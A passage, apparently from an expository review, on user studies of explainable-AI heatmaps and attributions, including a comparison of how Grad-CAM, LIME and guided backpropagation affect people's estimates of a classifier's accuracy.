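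Even a perfect heatmap showed participants only which part of the chart mattered. They still had to work out that a peak there meant one label and a valley the other. The fox maps had a similar limitation.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, although the group's accuracy was close to chance.

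Inaccurate attributions could therefore explain some failures, but they matter less when people can ignore them. Random heatmaps had little effect on people guessing ages, who could still look at the face and the AI's estimate. Inaccurate heatmaps are likely to do more harm when people depend on them to find something. Müller describes a 2024 study of simulated quality control in which misplaced highlights made people perform worse than they did without explanations.

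Accurate attributions have also failed to help people. BagNet's heatmaps and the weights in the apartment experiments were faithful by design, but people struggled to tell the heatmaps apart, and seeing the weights made participants less likely to correct unusual prices. Better attribution methods would not solve these problems on their own.

It is also unclear how accurate ordinary attributions are on Baer and colleagues' scale. They moved a highlight away from a known target, whereas researchers working with real models usually have to estimate faithfulness. A SHAP chart or Grad-CAM map comes with no figure to compare with their 70%.

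### Comparing saliency methods

The choice of saliency method can make some difference. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in an experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from one method for 12 classes of picture. For each class, they studied three photographs with maps, estimated how accurate the network was on that class, and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

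| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures, but better than guided backpropagation only for estimating the network's accuracy. The methods did not differ significantly in how much people trusted the maps or the network, or in how satisfied they were with the explanations, so asking users for their opinions would not have identified the method that helped them most.

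A different method, guided backpropagation, scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, while Grad-CAM scored best on two and LIME on one. Better scores were associated with more accurate human estimates on some measures but less accurate ones on others. For example, people's estimates were less accurate when LIME maps scored better on insertion, a common faithfulness test. These associations are uncertain because they come from only 12 classes.

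The faithfulness scores also conflict with earlier evidence. Kares and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did better than Grad-CAM on two of three faithfulness measures, but Grad-CAM had done better in Selvaraju and colleagues' masking test. Adebayo and colleagues had also found that guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when they reset a network's upper layers. The choice of test can therefore affect whether a method seems accurate enough.

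Every participant saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether even Grad-CAM was better than no map. The methods differed by only two or three points, much less than the gap between Grad-CAM's results for huskies and for foxes in Colin and colleagues' experiment.
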